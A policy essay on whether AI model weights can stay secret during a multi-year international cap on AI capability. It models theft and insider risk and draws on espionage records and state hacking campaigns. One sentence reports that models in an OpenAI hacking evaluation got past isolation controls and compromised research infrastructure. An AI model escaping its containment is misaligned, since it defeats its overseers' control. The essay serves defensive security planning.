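Whether a hundred copies matter depends on what the thief wants them for. A thief needs few copies to search an enemy's software for weaknesses or to advise people building a weapon. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited but were growing, partly because the leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage in hacking. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders couldn't try at the time, so he said China would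 have to steal it to learn what it could do. He added that the AI companies held a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities, which makes them more attractive targets.

A state with those motives gains little from being able to train an equal model in 5.7 years, because by then its targets will have fixed many of the weaknesses that the model could find today. To prevent such uses, the weights must be protected from the first day of the cap, however well inspectors control the chips.

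Large-scale AI research is different because it requires many copies of a model as well as chips for experiments. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects under Plan A. A stolen model wouldn't give the covert project more chips, but it could help it develop better algorithms. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI development could speed up the discovery of more efficient methods, which would compensate for limits on hardware. A thief with a few hundred copies of such a model might raise its own g and reach the next level of capability sooner.

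Scher and colleagues accept that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control running models as well as training them. Their draft mostly controls training, and they want the halt to begin before anyone builds such a model. The case for relaxed weight security is therefore stronger under a low ceiling like theirs than under Plan A, where the long pause begins at the level of the best human experts.

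### How the need for secrecy declines

Theft at time t gives the thief the capability T − t years early. The harm from a theft therefore shrinks steadily as T approaches, whereas under the stricter view it stays high until the cap ends. For a constant annual theft rate r, the expected head start is about rT²/2 years when rT is small. With a 2% annual theft rate and a cap that outlasts T, the exact expected head start is 0.3 years if g is 3 and 2.1 years if g is 1.5. Halving the rate of algorithmic progress from 3 to 1.5 makes T less than three times as long but the expected head start about seven times as large.

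The two views may hardly differ for a five-year cap. If T is 5.7 years, the weights need protection for the whole cap on either view. For a thirty-year halt, the same T would cut the protection period from thirty years to 5.7.

T also differs between attackers, which partly helps defenders. The states best able to steal weights are also best able to hide chips, so secrecy may stop mattering against them within a year or two. The weights would need protection from criminal groups with 80 chips for six years or more, but those groups are much less capable thieves. On this reasoning, an owner might need SL5 for a short time and something like SL3 for much longer.

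Relying on this view would be risky, because a state that could either train an equal model or steal one might well prefer to steal. Training a large model in secret means running tens of thousands of chips for months without anyone noticing the electricity use or the heat, while stolen weights fit on a few drives. If inspections are effective and the state has few hidden chips, it would need a long time to train an equal model, so the owner would need the strongest security for many years.

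Outsiders would not know how many chips a covert project had or which algorithms it used. Inspectors looking for a breakout should assume a rival has hidden many chips, but the people guarding the weights should assume it has hidden few. With fewer chips, a rival would take longer to train an equal model, so the weights would stay worth stealing for longer.

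## The view that no one can keep weights secret that long

According to Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, some people with experience in computer security think nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or at least that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he jokingly calls them "security doomers" but finds their view reasonable, since attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. He still thinks weights in particular are worth trying to protect.

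The second belief is much weaker under a cap, because a cap is meant to slow AI down. But if the first belief is right, no agreement should rely on secrecy.

### Greenblatt and jbash on a two-year standard

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and a commenter called jbash argued in an online thread about whether weights can be kept secret. They were discussing a plan for AI development, not a cap. Greenblatt thought the plan included too little about security. He wrote that once AI speeds up AI research about tenfold, developers will want "state-proof" protection for their weights, and soon afterwards for their algorithmic secrets.

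jbash, who had worked in what jbash called the formal security world, answered that fully state-proof security doesn't exist. Greenblatt then said what he meant by the term: a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He thought this roughly matched SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale.

Some of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. jbash took "top priority" to mean a goal as important to the Chinese state as its own survival, and flatly ruled out 80% protection over two years against an attacker with that goal. Greenblatt explained that he meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, which is RAND's OC5. jbash accepted that this was a weaker attacker but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect "a file that's in use" against it for two years.

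jbash gave technical and institutional reasons. RAND's measures leave out a number of standard spying techniques, according to jbash, and documents that define security levels tend to treat security as the enforcement of a policy, when the policy itself may have gaps. jbash also thought that no company would adopt the measures RAND does describe, especially the isolated network and the control of suppliers. In jbash's experience, people who ask for very high assurance refuse to do what it takes, then install something much weaker and call it equivalent. jbash suspected that this was already beginning in RAND's own wording, which allows strictly limited external connections to a "completely isolated" network.

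Anthropic may have provided a small example in May 2025, when it announced its ASL-3 protections. Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the company had narrowed the ASL-3 requirements about a week earlier. The protections no longer had to stop weight theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt wasn't so sure.

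Neither Greenblatt nor jbash offered data. Greenblatt defined a standard and guessed that SL5 would meet it, while jbash drew on professional experience. But even if Greenblatt is right, two years is a short time for a cap.

### From two years to ten

If the theft rate is constant, the chance of keeping the weights secret for ten years is the two-year chance raised to the fifth power. Greenblatt's 80% becomes 33%, and his 90% becomes 59%. He didn't propose his standard for a ten-year cap, so this extension is an inference. The 50% and 98% rows in the table are illustrative.

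| Chance of no theft in two years | In 4 months | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 80% | 96% | 57% | 33% | 4% |
| 90% | 98% | 77% | 59% | 21% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

Security at Greenblatt's standard would be good enough for today's race, but over ten years the weights would be about as likely to be stolen as to stay secret, or more likely. A 90% chance of keeping them secret for ten years requires about a 98% chance in each two-year period, so the theft rate would have to be a fifth to a tenth of what Greenblatt's standard allows.

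Assuming a constant rate could be too pessimistic. Greenblatt's 80 to 90% might mostly reflect uncertainty about whether the defences are good or leaky, as in the earlier example. If there is a 15% chance that they have a fatal flaw which a determined state would find within two years, and they otherwise hold, the ten-year figure is still about 85%. A constant rate could also be too optimistic, because an attacker who has spent two years placing a recruit and tampering with a supplier's hardware is probably more dangerous in the third year than in the first.

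Both effects are plausible, and it isn't clear which is larger. But starting from Greenblatt's numbers, one would need a good deal of confidence in the defences to conclude that the weights would probably stay secret for a decade. If jbash is right, even the 33% is too high.

### How secure the laboratories are now

Outsiders have repeatedly broken into the leading companies' internal systems. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a late-2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, describes several cases. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. The accounts gave them access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the repository that holds most of its code. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. In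 October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic mentioned business contacts and basic user records in its account of the incident.

OpenAI's own models have also broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal hacking evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure.

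There is no sign that anyone obtained weights in these cases, and OpenAI says its main code repository doesn't contain them. So the break-ins are weak evidence about how secure the weights are, since they may be much better defended. But three people with a commercial AI model still got a long way in, and they are much closer to the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers than to the top.

Estimates of how well the companies protect the weights are informed guesses. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3. He runs Palisade Research, which studies the misuse of AI, and was once one of two part-time security staff at Anthropic. Fifteen months later, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some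 were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the companies don't publish their levels. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people who want American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by about 2028.

*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes an April 2025 investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. Gladstone concluded that security at the leading laboratories was "completely inadequate" against states. Its researchers had heard of one attack on a large American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property. A former OpenAI researcher also told them about two weaknesses that would let a state steal weights, and said the company had left one unfixed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated.

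Some more recent claims are stronger but have less support. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was 90% sure Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the figure without evidence. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin gives his opinion that it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights now.

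The companies have made some security improvements. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and one person familiar with the matter said that it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. But no public evidence shows that any laboratory is near SL5. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington should stop treating the laboratories' security as a private business decision.

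### What a cap would change

The main reply to the sceptics is that laboratories are insecure because they are racing, and a cap would stop the race. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the companies' leaders can't give up speed for security while competition is so tense. Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost a company about a third of its budget, so a developer that was the only one to pay for it would fall behind. Arnold (2025) observes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. Under a cap, security could catch up with the models.

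Many of Thiergart's reasons for thinking SL5 is so difficult are also about time. She says that government clearances are too slow for the industry, that strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much, and that there isn't time to build a domestic supply chain. All three would matter less during a ten-year pause. She also wants developers to make their systems radically simpler, which should be easier when they run the same model for years.

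The people involved might also hate the rules less than jbash expects. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study of weight security, told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights, so the harshest rules would apply only to small groups. Governments could also make the rules compulsory. RAND has studied nuclear power, chemicals and health care for lessons on enforcing security standards in AI. jbash's experience of clients who refused to do what was necessary may be a poor guide to an industry where inspectors can shut a site down.

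This reply is fairly convincing about willingness, but there are two problems that extra time doesn't obviously solve.

One reason the weights may be hard to keep secret is that people want to use the capped models. Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract its weights through the connection. He contrasted this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a key can safely perform 100 million operations. A long cap would allow time for some of that trial and error, but the weights would be exposed in the meantime. Thiergart lists it as an open question whether developers could keep serving models at all under SL5. Serving a few cleared users at an isolated site would be much easier than serving the public, but companies would still compete to sell models at the cap, so they would still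 have a reason to connect them to the internet.

The other problem is that the weights need protection before the secure sites are ready. Ladish reports RAND's suggestion that some of the research needed for SL5 might take up to five years. As an illustration, if today's defences have a 50% chance of surviving two years of a top-priority effort, and five years of building raises that two-year chance to 98%, the chance that the weights are still secret after ten years is only about 17%, because most of the risk comes before the secure sites open.

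Governments can avoid this by building the sites first and training the most sensitive models inside them. Plan A more or less allows for this, since its most sensitive models come several years after the agreement. This would be harder under MIRI's draft, because the closed models that need guarding would already be in existing data centres when the agreement was signed. Gladstone's researchers warned that dozens of such sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level.

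### Designing a cap that expects theft

If the sceptics are right, governments could still agree on a cap, but they would have to write it assuming that weights will probably leak. There are a few ways to do this, all with drawbacks. Most of the drawbacks below are inferences, since the cited sources are mostly not about caps.

The mildest option is to keep fewer copies. Suppose twenty data centres hold a model and together just meet Greenblatt's figure of an 80% chance of secrecy over two years. If each site adds equally and independently to the risk, keeping the model at only two of them raises the ten-year chance of secrecy from 33% to 89%. The real gain would be smaller, because sites share software, suppliers and administrators, and one flaw could expose them all. Two sites could also serve far fewer users and would be tempting targets for sabotage. Gladstone's researchers described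 one attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

Deleting unused models has little downside at first, but alignment researchers might later want to study one, and if its training run was above the legal limit, nobody could lawfully train it again. Inspectors also can't prove that an owner has wiped every copy. Keeping a disconnected copy in a vault would be a reasonable compromise, since jbash's doubts were about a file in use. The vault's guards could still steal it, however.

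Governments could also set the ceiling below the level at which theft would be intolerable, but this would sacrifice much more. They would have to judge the model without its safeguards, since a thief could remove them. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open model, for a few hundred dollars. A thief could also keep improving the model for years, so the ceiling would need some margin below that level. The world would forgo everything that better models would have done in the meantime, including the alignment research expected under Plan A from AI systems near the level of human experts. If the best existing models are already past the level at which theft would be intolerable, as they may be for hacking, governments would have to withdraw models that people use now, which would be politically difficult.

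A low ceiling would make leaks less harmful, and leaks between rivals might even be somewhat useful. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that a country gains less from winning an AI race if the loser can steal the winning model, and the loser has less to fear. Better security therefore gives both more reason to race. Similarly, a government under a cap may have less reason to secretly exceed it if it expects its weights to be stolen. But this reasoning applies only to the main parties, not to criminal groups or countries outside the agreement, and Ladish argues that anyone willing to steal a powerful model is unlikely to be careful with it.

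That leaves planning for what to do after a theft, which is the approach jbash leaned towards. Some of this work could begin long before one happens. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments speed up technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. OpenAI wants defenders to use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before the same tools are widely available to attackers. Both would be useful even if nobody ever stole a model, but the defences might not be ready in time and might not work against every use of a stolen model.

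The agreement would also need a procedure for a suspected theft. Inspectors could search harder for covert compute, but their visits would be more intrusive and sometimes prompted by a false alarm. The parties could raise the ceiling so that lawful models stay ahead of the stolen one, but that would give up some of the delay the cap was meant to provide, and a party that wanted a higher ceiling would have a reason to claim a theft. It would be better to agree in advance on what counts as evidence. jbash doubted that developers would plan for theft at all, because they would first have to accept that their defences will probably fail.

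## How insider risk adds up over the years

An insider is someone with authorised access who steals the weights, leaks them or helps an outsider get them. Defences against hackers may do little to stop an insider. The risk grows with the number of people who have access, so a cap that could safely last ten years if 20 people had access might fail if 1,000 did.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose n people are able to take the weights, and each has the same small chance, p, of doing so in any year. One person gets through a year without betraying the secret with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, the chance that all n of them get through T years is (1 − p)^(nT), which for small p is about

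exp(−npT).

If each of n people with access has a chance p of betraying the secret in any given year, the chance that nobody does so in T years is about exp(−npT). This is the earlier formula exp(−rT) with r = np, counting only thefts by insiders. At an illustrative p of 1 in 10,000, the chance that nobody betrays the secret in ten years is 98% for 20 people, 82% for 200 and 37% for 1,000. To keep that chance at 90%, an owner could give access to about 105 people for ten years, or 35 for thirty.

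The formula depends only on person-years, so 200 people over ten years are as risky as 1,000 people over two. That makes sense for risks such as debt, grievance and coercion, which can turn an honest employee at any time.

A recruit planted by a foreign intelligence service is disloyal from the first day, so this risk depends on how many people the owner has ever admitted. An organisation with 200 posts and 20% yearly turnover hires 40 replacements a year. Over ten years it admits 600 people, including the original 200, but the number of person-years is 2,000, the same as with no turnover.

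An insider may turn after being given access or may be a plant from the start. Suppose n people have access at any time over T years, and each has a yearly chance p of turning. If A people are ever admitted, each with a chance q of being a plant, and every plant eventually succeeds, the chance of no betrayal is about exp(−npT − qA). Take 200 people with access over 10 years, and let q be 1 in 2,000. Without turnover, the chance of having no plants is 90%. With 20% turnover a year, 600 people are admitted in total and the chance falls to 74%. Including a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that each person turns, the chance of no betrayal is 61%.

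A long cap is therefore a reason to keep the same staff. But people who spend a decade looking after a model that nobody is allowed to improve could become bored or resentful, which would raise p.

### Estimates from exposed secrets

The values of p and q above are made up, and there is little evidence about the real ones. Grimes (2016) estimated something close to p in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which aimed to show that a conspiracy as large as a faked Moon landing would soon collapse. In his model, a single leak by any participant, deliberate or accidental, exposes the secret.

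Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate, about 1 in 240,000 a year, is based on 30,000 people over six years of PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure, based on 6,700 people over 25 years. The highest estimate, about 1 in 4,100 a year, is based on 500 people who worked in the FBI's forensic laboratories during six years of known problems with the laboratories' evidence.

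At the lowest estimate of the rate at which insiders leak, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% chance of exposure. At the highest estimate, only 21 could.

Even the highest estimate may be too low, because Grimes deliberately counted too many people. The 30,000 for PRISM is the National Security Agency's entire staff, and he acknowledges that far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 1,000 did, p would be about 1 in 8,000. But he also used only secrets that came out, which could make p too high. Grimes thinks the overcounting more than makes up for this, and he may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

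The estimates also don't fit weights well. In all three cases, someone exposed what they considered wrongdoing, and staff guarding weights under a public treaty may have less reason to do that. But a foreign government might make them a much better offer, and a secret sale wouldn't count as exposure in Grimes's model. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Its equation is valid only if the number of people stays constant, but Grimes applied it to a group whose members gradually die. The calculated probability that the secret had already come out rose to a peak and then fell, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time. He says his conclusions don't change because they assumed a constant number of people, but anyone using the model for a staff that grows or shrinks during a cap needs the corrected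 version. The later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses that version.

The model's yearly rate is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, so it can't exceed 1 however many people know the secret. This limit hardly matters for 200 people, but it makes the model understate the risk for hundreds of thousands.

### What is known about Americans who spied

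The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, set up in 1986 after the navy radioman John Walker had spied for 20 years, keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or related crimes. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses public sources to analyse 209 of them. The table shows how long their espionage lasted, and the bottom row is calculated from Herbig's counts.

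| Began spying | People | Intercepted before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |
| All | 209 | 26% | 18% | 29% | 27% |

Catching a spy within a year limits the damage to ordinary secrets, because it stops the spy from passing on new documents. But a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, so only the 26% of spies whom the authorities intercepted before they passed anything on would have failed to steal a model. And 27% spied for at least five years, the full length of the agreement that Finke proposes.

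Herbig is encouraged that the share of long spying careers has halved since the early Cold War. Some of the decline is probably an artefact, because someone who began in 2012 couldn't have spied for five years by 2015, and uncaught spies aren't in the data.

Some long spying careers ended through luck. Chi Mak, an engineer at an American defence contractor, had been a Chinese sleeper agent for decades. When the FBI secretly searched his home, it found the name of Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was buying American military information for China. Agents arrested Kuo in 2008, when he happened to be a guest at the house of James Fondren, a defence official. They looked into Fondren only after that arrest, though he had been writing reports for Kuo since 1997.

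Money was the only or main motive for 37% of those who began after 1990. Loyalty to another country or cause accounted for 35%, and disgruntlement for 15%. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, all of whom began before 1980. In the most recent group, 59% volunteered and 41% were recruited. This suggests that most of the known risk grows with person-years, though the database covers only people who were caught, and a well-trained plant is presumably less likely to be among them.

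Turning these figures into a rate requires the number of people who had access to secrets. If an average of three million Americans held security clearances over the period (an assumption for illustration), 209 offenders in 69 years is about one per million person-years. That rate is surely too low for people guarding weights, because it leaves out undiscovered spies and because most people with clearances know little that a foreign service would work hard to get.

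The next table gives the chance that no insider betrays the secret in ten years at each of these rates.

| Yearly chance per person | Basis | 20 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Known American spies, with an assumed three million clearances | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1 in 240,000 | Grimes's lowest estimate | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Illustration | 98% | 82% | 37% |
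| 1 in 4,100 | Grimes's highest estimate | 95% | 61% | 9% |

If 20 people have access, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is at least 95% at every rate in the table, but for 1,000 people the evidence is consistent with almost any chance. A government that doesn't know p would therefore do better to reduce the number of people with access than to estimate p more precisely. The true rate could still be higher than any in the table, since few people in the data were guarding something a rival state wanted as badly as it might want a model at the ceiling.

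### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the best-documented insider at an AI company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

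His alleged methods were simple. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the indictment accused him of copying text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them. This allegedly got them past the software Google used to stop confidential data leaving its network. The indictment also accused him of letting a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China.

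The Justice Department did not explain in its announcements how Google or the FBI discovered his theft. He was still working at Google when he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge sentenced him on 1 September to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

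The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's method wouldn't work well for weights, because 2,000 pages of plain text take up perhaps ten megabytes and a terabyte of weights is 100,000 times as much. But the case suggests that an employee with legitimate access can keep stealing for a long time, even at a company with a large security staff. The sentence seems a weak deterrent to someone who hopes to run a company with what he takes. Governments could attach heavier penalties to stealing weights under a cap, but these would do little to deter a spy who expects to leave the country before being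 caught.

The known leaks of weights involved people outside the developers. Meta had shared its 2023 model with approved researchers before the weights appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. An owner who counts only its own staff would therefore set n too low.

### Reducing the number who can steal

Most work with a model doesn't require the full weight file, so an owner can give staff interfaces that run the model but resist copying, as RAND suggests. If each person who could take the file has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, cutting their number from 1,000 to 20 raises the ten-year chance of secrecy from 37% to 98%.

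The official list of those 20 people may be too short, because someone who can change the interface's software or who repairs the servers might also be able to reach the file. Herbig found that 44% of the Americans who began spying after 1990 had no current security clearance. Some had an accomplice with access, and others stole material or kept it after their access ended.

Another measure is a two-person rule, which armed forces use for nuclear weapons and which here means that nobody can open or copy the file unless a second authorised person takes part. Suppose again that 200 people have access and p is 1 in 10,000, and that an insider goes undiscovered for three years on average. The chance that a new insider appears is then about 2% a year, and the chance that another is already in place is about 6%. The chance that two overlap is therefore about 0.12% a year, or about 1% over ten years,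 compared with 18% if one person can act alone.

This calculation assumes that the two insiders turn independently and then find each other. In practice, insiders often recruit people they know. In Herbig's most recent group, friends or relatives had brought in 41% of the recruits. If one insider in ten persuades a colleague to help, the ten-year risk in the example rises from 1% to about 3%, still far below 18%. A bigger problem may be that the second person approves requests without checking them. Ding allegedly found a colleague willing to scan his badge, and an engineer might approve a friend's request to copy the weights just as casually.

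Owners can also lower p and q by vetting people. Checks before hiring mainly help against plants. Continuous vetting checks financial, criminal and travel records throughout someone's employment to catch people who change later. It should help most with people who are in debt or have money they can't explain. It will do less about divided loyalties, and many spies have no suspicious income to find. Of the people in Herbig's most recent group whose payment is known, 68% received nothing, often because the authorities caught them first. Surveillance and tips make up about three-fifths of the known ways the authorities detected spies, so it probably matters a lot whether colleagues feel able to report a concern.

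Vetting also produces many false alarms, because plants are rare. In the example with 600 admissions and a q of 1 in 2,000, the expected number of plants is 0.3. A test that catches 90% of plants and wrongly flags 5% of honest people would, on average, find 0.27 plants and flag about 30 honest people, which is more than a hundred false alarms for each plant found. An owner can accept turning away 30 applicants, but treating 30 long-serving employees as suspects could create the grievances that vetting is supposed to detect.

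### When more guards make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article on nuclear security, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding guards can reduce security. Each extra guard is another person who might be disloyal and who may know exactly how the defences work. Sagan also warned that guards may become less careful when they expect others to catch what they miss, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks.

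An invented example shows the first effect. Suppose the staff create a theft risk of 2% a year. Each team of 50 guards stops half of the staff thefts that would otherwise succeed, but adds a 0.5% risk of its own, because each guard poses the same 1 in 10,000 risk as each staff member. One team lowers the total risk to 1.5%. A second team leaves it at 1.5%, because it removes only as much risk as it adds, and a third raises it to 1.75%.

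The example assumes that guards can reach the weights and that they don't catch one another. An owner can avoid much of the problem by denying guards access to the machines that hold the weights. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest against adding people whose work requires deep access, such as those who monitor the administrators.

A cap would add foreign inspectors as another such group. Under Plan A, each side may audit the other's data centres, so a site that tries to keep out foreign agents would still have to admit these inspectors. They might need to count chips and check what the chips are doing, but they shouldn't need to read the weights. If inspectors could verify a model's capability only by being given its weights, verification would defeat the secrecy that the cap depends on.

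### Why ideas leak differently

Most of these measures protect a file, but people can also carry research ideas or a model's architecture out in their heads, according to RAND. A two-person rule can't stop an engineer from remembering how a training method works. Memory made up 14% of the recorded ways of carrying information in Herbig's most recent group, compared with 5% in the first.

Ideas also leak unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights, including casual conversations, conference talks and screens that a visitor can read. The experts they consulted thought attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states, could easily exploit human contacts and weaknesses in staff or procedures.

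The number of person-years also grows faster for ideas. An employee who loses access to a weight file can no longer copy it, but a former researcher still knows the method. In the example of 200 posts with 20% turnover, 600 people know the method after ten years, and the total is about 4,000 person-years, compared with 2,000 for weights. At a p of 1 in 10,000, the chance of no betrayal over those ten years is 67% for ideas and 82% for weights. High turnover is therefore worse for ideas than for weights, even without counting planted recruits.

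Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing information so that few people know a complete method. At the top two levels, their measures include isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to conflict with productive research more than weight security does, because the measures affect much more of researchers' daily work. They also think an organisation could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 but its ideas only at level 2 if it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights.

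Scher and colleagues' range for the number of people able to do the forbidden research includes 10,000. If that many people knew a useful method and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing it on in a year, governments should expect about one leak a year. It may therefore be most realistic for governments to assume that a covert project will learn most of the methods known when the cap begins, and to use that assumption when estimating how soon the project could train an equally capable model.

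## State intrusion campaigns that last for years

A foreign state doesn't need a disloyal employee if its hackers can get into the owner's network and stay there. A state campaign can go on for years, whereas an ordinary break-in succeeds or fails within days. The intruders gain a foothold (lasting access to at least one machine) and often wait before they collect passwords and reach more of the network. If the defenders remove them, they try to get back in another way.

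A multi-year cap gives state intruders time to try repeatedly to steal the same weights file. The danger depends mostly on how long intruders go undetected and how likely each foothold is to lead to the weights. There is a fair amount of evidence about the first but almost none about the second.

### Five long campaigns

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 on hackers inside the Canadian telecoms manufacturer Nortel. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant described a Chinese military group that it called APT1. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 on an intrusion at the chipmaker NXP, and American agencies published an advisory in February 2024 on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. The most recent of the five campaigns is named after BRICKSTORM, malware that *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) links to suspected Chinese hackers.

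| Campaign | Victims | Length of access | What the intruders took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel, from 2000 or earlier | One company | Almost ten years | Technical papers, research reports, business plans, emails | Odd downloads from an executive's account in 2004 |
| APT1, from 2006 | 141 organisations | 356 days on average, 1,764 at most | Designs, business plans, emails | Mandiant's investigations for its clients |
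| NXP, 2017 to 2020 | One company | More than two years | Emails and files on chip designs | A separate breach at the airline Transavia |
| Volt Typhoon | American infrastructure operators | At least five years in some networks | Passwords and information about the networks | Investigations by agencies and companies |
| BRICKSTORM | American law firms, software providers and technology companies | 393 days on average | Emails of key people, source code | Mandiant's investigations since March 2025 |

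Nortel changed the stolen passwords in 2004 but did little else, according to Brian Shields, who led its internal investigation. The intruders stayed for years afterwards. The ten-year figure relies heavily on his account, so it is less certain than the averages for APT1 and BRICKSTORM, which come from many investigations.

APT1 tended to revisit its victims over months or years. Mandiant saw it take 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months. At that average pace, copying a one-terabyte weight file would take about seven weeks, so the file's size offers little protection if the intruders have a year and nobody monitors outgoing data.

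The American agencies think Volt Typhoon, which wasn't after commercial secrets, wanted to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. That meant keeping its access current indefinitely. At one organisation, it probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years.

The BRICKSTORM intruders prepared for being caught. They usually controlled two or more devices in reserve. In one case, they planted a new copy of the malware after the victim had begun investigating, set to stay silent until a date months later. Yoder and colleagues take this as evidence that the intruders were watching the response and adapting to it. In several other cases, the intruders had already removed the malware, and investigators found it only in old backups.

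So an owner that has removed an intruder can't be sure the campaign is over. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's yearly statistics, says that this kind of access routinely survives standard clean-up (Kutscher, 2026).

### How long intruders stay before discovery

Most intrusions are much shorter than these. The median dwell time (the time an intruder spends inside a network before discovery) was 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In 2011, the firm's median was 416 days.

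Some of this apparent progress has little to do with spies. Criminals who encrypt a company's files want the company to know. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attackers told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. State hackers have no reason to do this, and the median espionage intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 122 days.

In the two best-measured Chinese campaigns, the average intrusion lasted 356 days for APT1 in 2013 and 393 days for BRICKSTORM in 2025. The campaigns involved different groups and victims, so the increase doesn't show that defences have become worse. But it gives little reason to think that the improvement in the overall figure extends to the most careful intruders.

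An average and a median aren't directly comparable, because a few very long intrusions raise the average a lot but barely move the median. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 122 days would correspond to an average of 176. BRICKSTORM therefore seems to have gone undetected for much longer than is typical of espionage cases, though such long intrusions may be the right comparison when the target is a model that no one may lawfully surpass.

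All of these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, such as one that began in 2022 and is still going on, so the true averages are probably longer. In September 2025 Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

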